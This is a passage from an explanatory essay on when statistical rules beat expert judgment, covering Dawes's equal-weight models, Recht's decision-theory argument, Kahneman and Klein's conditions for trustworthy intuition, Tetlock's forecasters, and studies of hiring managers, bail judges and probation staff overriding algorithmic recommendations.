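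- **There is enough data to do better.** Dawes says regression needs about 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do.

The number of cases explains much of the table. The studies of students' grades had 90 students and 10 cues, and equal weights did slightly better than regression. The MMPI study had 861 patients and 11 scores, or 78 patients per score, and regression did far better, by .46 to .34. Even so, Goldberg's formula, which gives equal weight to just five of the scores, had a validity of .44 for the same patients. Choosing the right scores worked nearly as well as finding the best weights, though someone had to study patients with known diagnoses to choose them.

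The best-known exception to the success of copied formulas also depended on how the researchers prepared the cues. In 1976, Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to judge from five financial ratios which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and formulas copied from their judgments classified 72% correctly. Goldberg noticed that a few firms had extreme values on some ratios. After he rescaled the ratios, 72% of the formulas did better than the officers they came from. But a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly on its own.

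Equal weights can also be used when no outcomes have been recorded. In the 1970s, Denver's police department and its critics disagreed about which bullets officers should carry. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to injure people, and the city adopted it. This shows that people accepted the rule, but its accuracy couldn't be tested without recorded outcomes.

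### Recht's derivation

Dawes's results show that a rough rule can be nearly as good as the best linear one. Recht asks why experts so rarely beat good rules. His answer uses a standard argument from decision theory, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

A hypothetical parole board is reviewing 150 prisoners, and its records show only whether each has earlier convictions. Of the 100 without earlier convictions, 10 will fail on parole, as will 20 of the 50 who have them.

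1. **Choose a score.** Before making any predictions, the board picks a function S(p, y) that gives a number to each pair of prediction p and outcome y, where y is 1 for failure and 0 for success. In this example lower numbers are better. The board will judge each forecaster by the average of these numbers over all 150 prisoners.
2. **Group identical cases.** Prisoners with the same recorded data go in the same group. Nothing on record distinguishes them, so a forecaster who uses only the record has to give them all the same prediction.
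3. **Write out each group's score.** If a share q of the group fails, its average score is q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0). The overall average is the average of these group scores, weighted by the size of each group.
4. **Find the best prediction for each group.** A prediction for one group doesn't affect the score of another, so the board can choose the best p for each separately. The expression in step 3 contains no information about the prisoners except q. The best prediction therefore depends only on the group's failure rate and the chosen score.

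With the Brier score, which squares the gap between prediction and outcome, the best predictions are the two groups' failure rates, 10% and 40%. If the board instead counts correct yes-or-no predictions, it should predict success for everyone, because most people in both groups succeed.

Now suppose the board gives itself 3 penalty points for releasing someone who fails and 1 for holding someone who would have succeeded. For a group with failure rate q, releasing a prisoner adds 3q points on average and holding one adds 1 − q, so the board should hold anyone whose group fails more than a quarter of the time. The failure rates are the same as before, but the new scoring changes the decision. The board now releases the prisoners without earlier convictions and holds the rest.

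Once people agree to judge forecasters by their average score, they have in effect decided that the best forecaster applies a statistical rule. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*. An expert who uses only the same records as the rule can at most match it.

The derivation also shows how inconsistency makes predictions less accurate. Suppose an expert gives half the prisoners with earlier convictions a 30% chance of failing and the other half 50%, depending on mood. The average prediction of 40% is right, but each prediction is off by 0.1. That adds 0.01 to the expert's expected Brier score, raising it from 0.24 to 0.25.

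Recht concludes that statistical rules are more accurate than clinical intuition "almost by definition". This is true of the best possible rule, which someone could find only after seeing all the outcomes. A usable rule relies on failure rates estimated from earlier cases, and those estimates can be poor. Burgess's parole study recorded 21 factors. If each is either favorable or unfavorable, there are 2²¹ possible groups, or about 2.1 million. Burgess had only 3,000 men, so nearly every group would have been empty.

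Simple rules help with this problem. By counting favorable factors, Burgess reduced the 2.1 million groups to 22, one for each count from 0 to 21. This threw away information, since men with the same count could differ in many ways, but it left enough men in most groups for a usable estimate. Recht's argument explains why the best rule is so hard to beat, and Dawes's findings suggest that a crude rule that adds up sensible cues usually comes close to it.

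### What the derivation assumes

The argument depends on four conditions, and it is far from obvious that developers' metrics for AI models meet them.

**Known outcomes.** To estimate failure rates, someone must record what happened in each case, using a small number of categories. Without outcomes, people can still build equal-weight rules and formulas that imitate judges, but they can't tell how accurate these are. Outcomes are also often missing for the people a rule turns down. A parole board that always follows its rule never learns how the prisoners it held would have behaved if released.

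One condition for simple rules to do so well is that the expert knows only a fixed set of recorded data. An expert who notices a rare and decisive fact outside the record, such as a broken leg, can split a group into smaller ones with different rates and so beat a rule that doesn't use the fact. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) discusses doctors who see facts about their patients that treatment guidelines leave out. If doctors used these facts perfectly, letting them choose would be better than making them follow the guideline, but if they don't, the guideline may be better.

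Leaving treatment to individual choice can produce much better or much worse results than requiring one treatment for everyone. Suppose treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 50%. Requiring A for everyone guarantees a 60% success rate. By Manski and Sheshinski's formula, individual choice could produce anything from 10% to 100%. The rate would be 100% if every patient could be helped by A or B and got the right one, and 10% if those same patients always got the wrong one. To decide whether to trust its doctors' discretion, a hospital therefore needs to know how well they use it, as well as the average success rate of each treatment.

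**A future like the past.** Failure rates from earlier cases are useful only if new cases resemble them. Recht notes that if the population changes completely, neither the expert nor the rule can predict reliably. Partial change is the harder case, since an alert expert might notice the change while the rule keeps using the old rates.

The derivation takes average performance as the goal, so it rates a forecaster who makes many good predictions and a few terrible mistakes the same as a steadier one with the same average. A board can give terrible mistakes more weight, as in the parole example, but it has to choose the weight beforehand.

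### Stale rules, lost expertise and scoring by averages

Recht worries most about what happens after an institution adopts a rule. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because accuracy falls as people's behavior changes. By contrast, Recht says medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades, although they become ineffective within a few years.

Dawes and colleagues argued that rules need not be rigid, because people can update them as new outcomes come in, and often do so more systematically than experts update their intuitions. Few psychologists check years later whether their predictions about clients came true, and those who do may misremember what they predicted. Dawes and colleagues cite Donald Rubin's study of how 82 law schools could best combine college grades and admission test scores to predict students' performance. Weights fitted to a single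 school's last class were unstable. Rubin moved each school's weights partway toward the average for all the schools, and the adjusted weights generally predicted the next year's results better than either the school's original weights or the average.

This shows that institutions can keep rules up to date, but not that they do. Recht's example of medical risk scores is about neglect, and a better updating method doesn't help a hospital that never uses it. A rule that was more accurate than doctors when it was new may no longer be so ten years later, so the sensible comparison is between the rule as the hospital will actually maintain it and doctors as they actually work.

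Recht also warns that people who defer to software all day lose their skills and become complacent, though he gives no figures for how much skill they lose. The concern is serious even if one accepts all of Dawes's evidence, because rules depend on experts to choose the cues and often to record them. If pathologists became worse at reading slides, a formula that combined their readings would become worse too.

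The deepest disagreement is about whether averages should apply to individual cases. Meehl wanted to judge clinicians by their record even when they say a particular patient is different. He wrote that "we would be well advised to ignore" a clinician who does worse than the actuarial table in those cases too.

Recht objects that the people affected by a decision care more about what happens to them than about the average. This isn't a convincing argument against statistical prediction, because the odds matter even to someone who faces a risk only once, as the Russian roulette example shows.

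Recht is more convincing when he says that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out. A judge may accept the rule's estimate of the risk and still release a prisoner to care for a dying parent. If the prisoner offends again, a scoring system that counts only new crimes will record the decision as a mistake, even though the judge's prediction was no worse than the rule's. An institution can use Meehl's argument to check predictions, but not to decide which outcomes to count or how much each should matter.

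Meehl's test also depends on the expertise that Recht fears losing. An institution can find out whether experts can spot exceptions only if it lets them keep making their own predictions and record them before the outcomes are known. A hospital whose doctors only enter data into a program has no such record, so it can't tell whether they still notice anything the program misses.

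## When can an expert's intuition be trusted?

An expert's intuition is most trustworthy when a task has stable regularities and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached this conclusion in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), after spending several years looking for where they disagreed. Both were psychologists, but Kahneman was known for experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong, while Klein had studied people who make good decisions under pressure, such as fire commanders. They expected to argue but found that they differed mostly in temperament, in that Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts embarrassed and Klein enjoyed hearing about bureaucratic procedures that failed.

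Kahneman's and Klein's research traditions had also held experts to different standards. Kahneman's colleagues usually compared an expert with the best available formula, while Klein's compared experts with the most respected people in the same job. An experienced clinician can be better than a novice and worse than a formula, so the two groups could judge the same person differently and both be right.

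### Intuition as recognition

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 firefighters, who had 23 years of experience on average, about difficult incidents they had commanded (*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, 1988). The researchers examined 156 moments when a commander could have acted differently. They found signs that the commander had compared two or more options in fewer than 12% of them. In over 80%, the commander recognized a familiar type of situation and did what usually works.

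Klein (2011), in *Insight*, recalls a commander who insisted that he had made no decisions at his last fire, although he had chosen between two options without noticing that he had a choice. He had seen smoke at the back of a house, assumed it was a kitchen fire and sent a crew inside with a hose. Klein asked why he hadn't kept everyone out and sprayed water through a back window. The commander explained that this would have driven the fire further into the house. He would have attacked from outside only if there had been some complication, such as another house close by.

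In the second stage of Klein's model, the expert imagines carrying out the first idea and looks for problems. Another commander had to rescue a semiconscious woman lying on the struts of a highway sign. He rejected the usual harness because he could picture it injuring her back or endangering his crew. Then he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder, and could imagine no problems. But the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slid out of it as the crew lifted her. Firefighters on a ladder below caught her.

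These interviews show how commanders remember making decisions, but they don't show how good the decisions were, and nobody counted how often the first idea was the best one. Chess is easier to study because researchers can measure the players' skill and the quality of their moves. William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed people a chess position and asked them to reconstruct it. Masters did much better than novices if the position came from a real game, but no better if the pieces were placed at random. The masters had learned to recognize meaningful patterns, and Simon later wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition."

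Even so, experts need more than recognition. In *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, Vidulich and Tsang (2026) compared games that 20 grandmasters played at about three minutes per move with games they played against the same opponents at about 7.5 seconds per move. Chess software found improvements on 20% of the moves in the slow games and 27% in the fast ones. The average mistake also grew, from the equivalent of about one pawn to one and a half. In an earlier experiment that they describe, strong players kept their first idea 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% in hard ones. So an expert's first impression is often good, but in a difficult case the expert needs time to check it.

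Experts can also know where to look. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes a study in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. First reading a list of everything visible in the photograph made inexperienced doctors more accurate, but it made family doctors and dermatologists less accurate. The list was correct but included many irrelevant details, and it seems to have disrupted the experienced doctors' usual way of examining a patient. A checklist that helps beginners may therefore make experts less accurate.

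### Regularity and feedback

If intuition is recognition, it can be trusted only when the task contains cues that indicate what will happen, which is Kahneman and Klein's first condition. The expert doesn't have to know how to name the cues. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could sometimes tell that an infant was developing a serious infection before blood tests showed it, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified the signs they had used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Kahneman and Klein give no figures for false alarms, so the case is better evidence that useful cues existed than that the nurses were usually right.

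In the stock market, by contrast, if public information reliably showed that a stock was about to rise, traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price. A trader with decades of experience may therefore have had no reliable patterns to learn from. A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance, though. Good poker players lose many hands, but their choices improve their odds of winning.

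The second condition is that the expert has had an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". A common estimate is that reaching the highest levels of skill takes 10,000 hours of practice, although some chess players have become grandmasters in about 3,000. Years in a job are a poor substitute for such practice, because people stop improving if the work no longer challenges them.

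People can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment *kind* if its feedback is prompt and clear, and *wicked* if its feedback misleads people. One of his examples is an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues. Because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

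Missing information is a more ordinary problem. A store manager with unsold stock knows exactly how far the order exceeded demand, but one who sells out doesn't know how far demand exceeded the order. According to Larrick and Feiler, this leads people to underestimate demand, even when they have training and an incentive to be accurate.

Kahneman and Klein think the first condition explains much of the evidence for statistical rules. The studies that followed Meehl's book mostly involved noisy problems with weak cues, which people can easily overlook or use inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein say these studies have not shown clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used.

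They add that formulas also do better in extremely predictable tasks, because people's attention lapses. So someone who meets both conditions has probably learned something real, but a rule could still be more accurate. The judges in Dawes's ellipse task, for instance, did well but were less accurate than a simple sum.

### Which tasks produce skilled experts?

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers mostly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists mostly studied experts whose subject matter is stable, such as physicists. He also listed the features of tasks that experts tend to do well or badly.

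| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | It changes |
| They judge things | They judge behavior |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Experts disagree |
| Problems are more predictable | Problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | Each task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
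| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| Experts can break the problem into parts | They cannot |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |
| *Examples:* livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors | *Examples:* stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |

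These ten features are tendencies, not requirements. Weather forecasters, for example, are among the best experts studied, even though weather changes constantly. Some features may also result from expertise rather than cause it, since people can build decision aids more easily once they understand a problem well. The entry about errors may reflect how people learn, since they have less reason to hide mistakes in a field where people expect some.

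### Tetlock's political forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts in one of the less promising fields. For almost 20 years he collected forecasts from about 280 people whose work involved political or economic prediction, including economists, journalists and intelligence analysts. As Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, participants usually divided ten points among three possible outcomes according to how likely each seemed, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

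Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, put the total at about 28,000 predictions. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000, probably because it counts each prediction's three possible outcomes separately. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did best.

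Qualifications and access to classified information made little difference to forecasting accuracy, but style of thinking mattered. The experts Tetlock called *hedgehogs* applied one big idea to many subjects and often described events as certain or impossible. Those he called *foxes* drew on many sources, changed their minds more readily and spoke in probabilities. The foxes did slightly better than random guessing and sometimes slightly better than the simple rule, while the hedgehogs did worse than chance.

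In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a forecasting tournament among five teams. Tetlock's team recruited 2,400 volunteers, assigned them different ways of approaching the questions, and had statisticians combine their forecasts. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he later said the results suggested that people could identify and develop forecasting talent in ways his earlier research had not found.

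That finding qualifies Kahneman and Klein's pessimism about political forecasting but doesn't overturn it. They called long-term political forecasting "simply impossible", whereas a tournament can score only questions whose answers are known before it ends. Regular scoring can give forecasters the feedback that pundits usually lack, but some events would still be unpredictable. Gardner and Tetlock point out that even weather forecasts are little better than a coin flip beyond about a week.

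### Why confidence is a poor guide

When Tetlock's experts were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened only about 70% of the time. The Brier score, where lower is better, can measure the effect of this overconfidence. Someone who gives a 90% chance to events that happen 70% of the time has an average score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as a person who knows nothing and always answers 50%. A forecast of 70% would have scored 0.21. The experts in this example know something useful, but their overconfidence cancels the whole benefit.

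Weather forecasters can do far better. In a 1977 study that Larrick and Feiler cite, it rained about 90% of the time when forecasters had given a 90% chance of rain. Experienced bridge players are similarly good at judging their chances. Both groups make many predictions and soon find out whether they were right.

Confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy, partly because it depends on how well the evidence fits together, even if the evidence is weak or repetitive. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate. He named this feeling the *illusion of validity*.

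An unskilled intuition can also feel exactly like a skilled one. Kahneman and Klein ask readers to guess the college grade average of Julie, who read fluently at age four. Most people immediately think of a grade average about as impressive as her early reading. If her reading was two standard deviations above average and the correlation between early reading and college grades is .20, the best linear prediction puts her grades only 0.4 standard deviations above average. People have answered the easier question of how impressive Julie's reading was, and they can't tell this from how their guess feels.

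Experts are better at noticing that a situation is strange. *Intuitive Decision Making* (2015) retells Klein's case of a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on what seemed to be a simple kitchen fire, but the fire kept coming back. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor they had been standing on collapsed. He credited extrasensory perception, but he more likely knew how a kitchen fire should respond to water and sensed that this one was responding differently. That kind of unease can be worth investigating even if the expert can't explain it, but its strength doesn't show how likely it is to be correct.

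### Skilled at one task, unskilled at the next

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, the good performers and the bad. Kahneman and Klein call this mixture of strong and weak performance *fractionated expertise* and think it is normal. For example, an auditor may be excellent at checking accounts receivable but poor at detecting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

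An expert's intuition can be reliable for one part of a job and unreliable for another. A financial analyst can learn to estimate what a company is worth, because earnings and competition are informative. Predicting whether its stock will rise is a different task, since the price already reflects what other analysts know. Both the analyst and their clients may trust the stock prediction because the analyst understands the company well.

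Feedback on an easier task can add to experts' overconfidence about a harder one. A psychotherapist may see every week how a patient responds to a conversation, but rarely learn how the patient is doing ten years later. Success in these conversations can make the therapist confident about predicting long-term outcomes. People in jobs with clear standards and direct consequences seem to know their limits better. Klein's examples include structural engineers, who will refer a question about an unfamiliar material to somebody else.

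### Are the conditions circular?

The first condition explains nothing if the only evidence that a task is regular is that experts do well at it. Kahneman and Klein come close to this mistake with Tetlock's forecasters. They say the result of his study was not obvious in advance, then treat the experts' consistent failure as a sign that the problem was in the environment.

One way to check whether a task contains usable cues, without relying on the experts' success, is to see whether any formula predicts new cases better than the base rate does. The Pennsylvania parole formula narrowly passed this test, and Tetlock's statistical models also passed. Failure is less informative, because the formula may lack a cue that people notice. For example, a formula built from hospital records alone might have missed the signs that the neonatal nurses saw.

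Another check is to give experts the same cases twice without telling them. If a person's first and second judgments correlate .36, and chance errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the judgments' validity can't be higher than √.36, or .60. Low consistency therefore rules out high accuracy, but high consistency doesn't establish it, since an astrologer can apply the same invalid system every time.

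People can still apply the conditions very loosely. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI uses experts' standards to grade answers from AI models. It suggests that important tasks in intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, although Shanteau lists both intelligence analysts and court judges as poor performers. Some tasks within those professions may well qualify, but showing this requires naming the task and the feedback people get on it. The paper also reports that its experts agreed fairly well on whether news answers were neutral (.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). That makes the standard usable, but it doesn't show that the experts can predict anything.

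### Four questions about claimed expertise

A scored record of past predictions is the best evidence of skill. If there is no such record, the answers to these questions can at least show whether the expert had a chance to acquire that skill.

1. **How many cases has the expert judged and later learned the outcome of?** Someone who guesses at random between two equally likely outcomes has about a 17% chance of getting at least 7 out of 10 right, but only about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 35 out of 50. An AI tester may have had thousands of conversations with models but seen the results of only a few releases.
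2. **How fast was the feedback?** A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's rain can compare the prediction with the weather while still remembering the reasons for it. A pundit who predicts a revolution within ten years can't.
3. **How clear was the outcome?** Two people should be able to agree on whether the prediction came true. The expert also needs to see the cases that went the other way, such as rejected job applicants, and must not have caused the outcome, as the typhoid doctor did.
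4. **How stable is the task?** The cues that mattered in past cases must still matter, and the new question must be the same kind of question. An analyst's record of valuing companies is little help in judging the same analyst's predictions of stock prices.

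## What happens when experts may overrule the rule?

Experts who can overrule a statistical rule usually do worse than the rule alone, though a few may do better. In most studies in Meehl's tradition, the expert and the rule made separate predictions. Researchers have since studied people in hiring, bail and the supervision of offenders who saw a rule's recommendation and could reject it.

### As clear as a broken leg

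In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies on Friday, but nobody would still trust it after learning that he had broken his leg. Each kind of fact like this may be rare, but there are many kinds, and together they could affect a sizable share of cases. Grove and Meehl therefore reject the argument that such facts are too rare to matter.

In his 1957 paper *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Meehl wrote that people mostly have to use their heads because no formula exists. If there is one and the expert disagrees with it, Meehl would let the expert overrule it when the situation is "as clear as a broken leg", and otherwise "very, very seldom".

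Anyone can check that the professor with the broken leg is in a hip cast, and everyone agrees that a man in a hip cast will stay at home. A parole board member who wants to release a high-risk prisoner because he seems sorry is on weaker ground. The member may have misread him, and even sincere remorse may have little to do with whether he offends again. Grove and Meehl think most of the special circumstances that experts cite are doubtful in the same two ways: the expert may be wrong about the fact or about its effect on the outcome.

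### Counting the overrides

When an expert says "this one is different", Meehl's reply is to count how often the expert is right when saying so.

Suppose a rule makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right, and an expert reverses 100 of the 1,000 predictions. Each reversal is right exactly when the rule was wrong. If 60 of the reversals are right, the expert corrects 60 mistakes and adds 40 new ones, so the number of correct predictions rises to 820. If only 30 are right, the expert corrects 30 mistakes and adds 70, and the number falls to 760.

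So overrides have to be right more than half the time to help, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. That is hard because the rule is wrong in only 200 of the 1,000 cases. Reversing 100 cases at random would correct about 20 mistakes and add 80, leaving 740 cases correct. The expert with 30 correct reversals was better than chance at spotting the rule's mistakes, but still lowered the number of correct cases. To break even, an expert has to notice something that is four times as common among the rule's mistakes as among its successes. For a rule that is right 95% of the time, it would have to be 19 times as common.

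Weaker evidence can justify overruling the rule when the rule's prediction is uncertain. If the rule gives a parolee a 45% chance of failing, a small additional fact could reasonably change the prediction.

The break-even point also moves if one mistake is worse than the other. In the earlier parole example, the penalty was 3 points for releasing someone who fails and 1 for holding someone who would have succeeded. With those penalties, an expert who holds 100 prisoners that the rule would have released, and is right about 30 of them, avoids 90 penalty points and incurs 70. But a rule with a sensible cut-off already takes the penalties into account, so to justify overriding it, the expert needs to know something about the particular prisoner, and a general wish to be careful is not enough.

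Grove and Meehl use similar arithmetic to argue that experts' overrides tend to be wrong. Experts and the formula have the same success rate on the cases where they agree, so if experts were right in most of the other cases, they would have the better record overall. In the comparative studies, experts seldom have the better record.

The arithmetic is sound, but it covers all disagreements, and many of them don't involve broken legs. As Grove and Meehl acknowledge, experts often disagree with a formula only because they weigh the same facts badly or inconsistently. For example, an expert might disagree with a formula 200 times. In 20 of these cases the expert has noticed a rare fact and is right 16 times, and in the other 180 the expert is right 70 times. Overall, the expert is right 86 times and the formula 114 times. Yet someone who followed the expert in those 20 cases and the formula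 in the rest would be right 126 times, 12 more than the formula alone.

In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They proposed that, if good overrides turned out to exist, experts should be taught that the formula is usually better and that they should set a high threshold for departing from it.

### Hiring managers

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call center work. Turnover was expensive because the first several weeks were paid training and the median worker left after 99 days. The firms began giving applicants an online test, and an algorithm turned their answers into a green, yellow or red score. Managers saw the scores but could hire whomever they preferred.

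After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. The researchers counted how often each of 445 managers made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant over an available green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. On average, managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, compared with other managers at the same location who chose from similar applicants. If managers made exceptions because they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

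The records show who was hired but not who received an offer, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants declined offers. The pattern also held in groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where refusals were less likely to explain the exceptions. The researchers also compared workers hired as exceptions with higher-scoring applicants from the same group whom the manager passed over and hired later. The greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them. They stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, but that estimate is too imprecise to mean much.

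The researchers found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour at the six firms with data on it. Any managers there who accepted shorter stays to get more productive workers do not seem to have got them.

The study doesn't show that every exception was a mistake, and it didn't randomly assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions. These managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, their intuition was unlikely to be reliable.

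### Bail judges

Bail is harder to study because nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) works around this problem using 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city.

An algorithm scored defendants on factors such as age and previous arrests. It recommended releasing about 84% of them and detaining the rest. The 62 judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. They usually decided from a written report, which also contained information that the algorithm did not use, such as a description of the charges and whether the defendant was homeless.

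The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random within each shift, so the judges had similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate how often all the defendants below that score would have missed court or been arrested again. They could then compare a judge who released 80% of defendants with the algorithm releasing the lowest-scoring 80% or so. The release rates had to match because a lenient judge could otherwise look inaccurate just for releasing more people.

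The judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that releasing everybody would have lowered this rate to 14.7%, which would mean the people the judges detained were less risky than those they released. However, the difference between these two rates is small compared with its margin of error.

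The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes, or weighted each offense by its estimated cost to society, so they seem to hold even if the judges worried more about violence than about missed court dates.

The remaining 10% of judges, about six people, appear to have done better than the algorithm. The standard error is six percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or as high as a fifth. Luck is unlikely to explain the differences between judges, because their performance in the first half of their cases correlated .64 with their performance in the second half, after an adjustment for statistical noise. But these differences in skill don't prove that the best judges beat the algorithm.

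To see what the better judges were doing, the researchers built a formula that imitated judges' decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists. The better judges outperformed the formula copied from them, so they were probably getting something useful from information the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges did worse than the formula copied from them, so the same kind of information seems to have made their decisions more erratic.

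In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic facts such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release. These comparisons are only suggestive, partly because the "high-skill" group was broad, including every judge except those the data showed, with at least 90% probability, to be worse than the algorithm.

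A court would have trouble identifying its best judges in advance. They had no more experience than the others, and they overrode the algorithm about as often. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but no other characteristic clearly predicted skill. Judges also cannot assume that they belong to the talented minority. Grove and Meehl had similarly argued that if one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, a clinician without a track record has no grounds for claiming to be one of them.

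### Scores for the risk of reoffending

Prison and probation staff often use a points system to place people in risk levels, then change the level if they disagree. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* covers about 40,000 people in Ontario. Staff changed the level in 15.4% of cases, and raised it in 94.1% of those. The changed levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

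*Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty) reports the same result for young offenders in Ohio. The original and adjusted risk levels both predicted reoffending, but the original levels predicted it better. In Québec, staff overrode the score for about a third of 597 young offenders, again mostly upward, and this did not improve accuracy.

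This evidence is weaker than the bail study's because raising someone's risk level can lead to closer supervision. That supervision may prevent a crime, which makes a correct override look like a mistake, or it may only make violations easier to detect, which can make a mistaken override look correct. Still, when staff changed a level they almost always raised it, even though rare facts such as a broken leg should sometimes make a person less dangerous than the score suggests.

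### Why people override too often

Fear of blame is one plausible reason for the upward overrides. An officer who lowers someone's risk level may have to explain the decision if that person commits a crime, while an officer who raises it unnecessarily will probably never hear about the mistake.

A recommendation can shift this risk of blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation may change the consequences of a decision for the judge, who can presumably point to the recommendation if things go wrong.

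Public pressure alone doesn't seem to make people better at choosing when to override a rule. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual habits soon after the vote.

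Experts also misjudge their own record, because they remember the cases in which they could have corrected the formula's mistake and forget those in which they would have overruled a correct prediction. Grove and Meehl quote the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote that "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss".

People can also lose faith in a good algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict how well business students would do from their applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model's predictions and how accurate they were. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own. In the first experiment, about two-thirds of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with about a quarter of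 those who had. The model was more accurate than the participants, but even those who had seen it outperform them tended to reject it.

This reaction makes sense if people expect an algorithm to be nearly perfect. A rule that is right in 800 of 1,000 cases makes 200 visible mistakes. An expert who would have made 300 mistakes on the same cases may regard each of their own as an understandable exception.

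Later experiments suggest that people don't dislike algorithms in general. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people advice on numerical estimates, described as coming from either an algorithm or other people. Participants usually gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate. This reluctance may be strongest among the people most likely to have the power to overrule an algorithm.

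Dietvorst and his colleagues found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only a few points. An institution could therefore limit the damage from overrides by letting managers adjust an applicant's score slightly. This may keep them from ignoring the test altogether, and small adjustments can change the decision only when the applicant is near the cut-off, where the rule's decision is least certain.

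### Which overrides help

An override is most likely to help when the expert has information the rule lacks. A judge who overrides the algorithm to detain a defendant because of a long criminal record is usually counting the record twice, since the algorithm has already used it.

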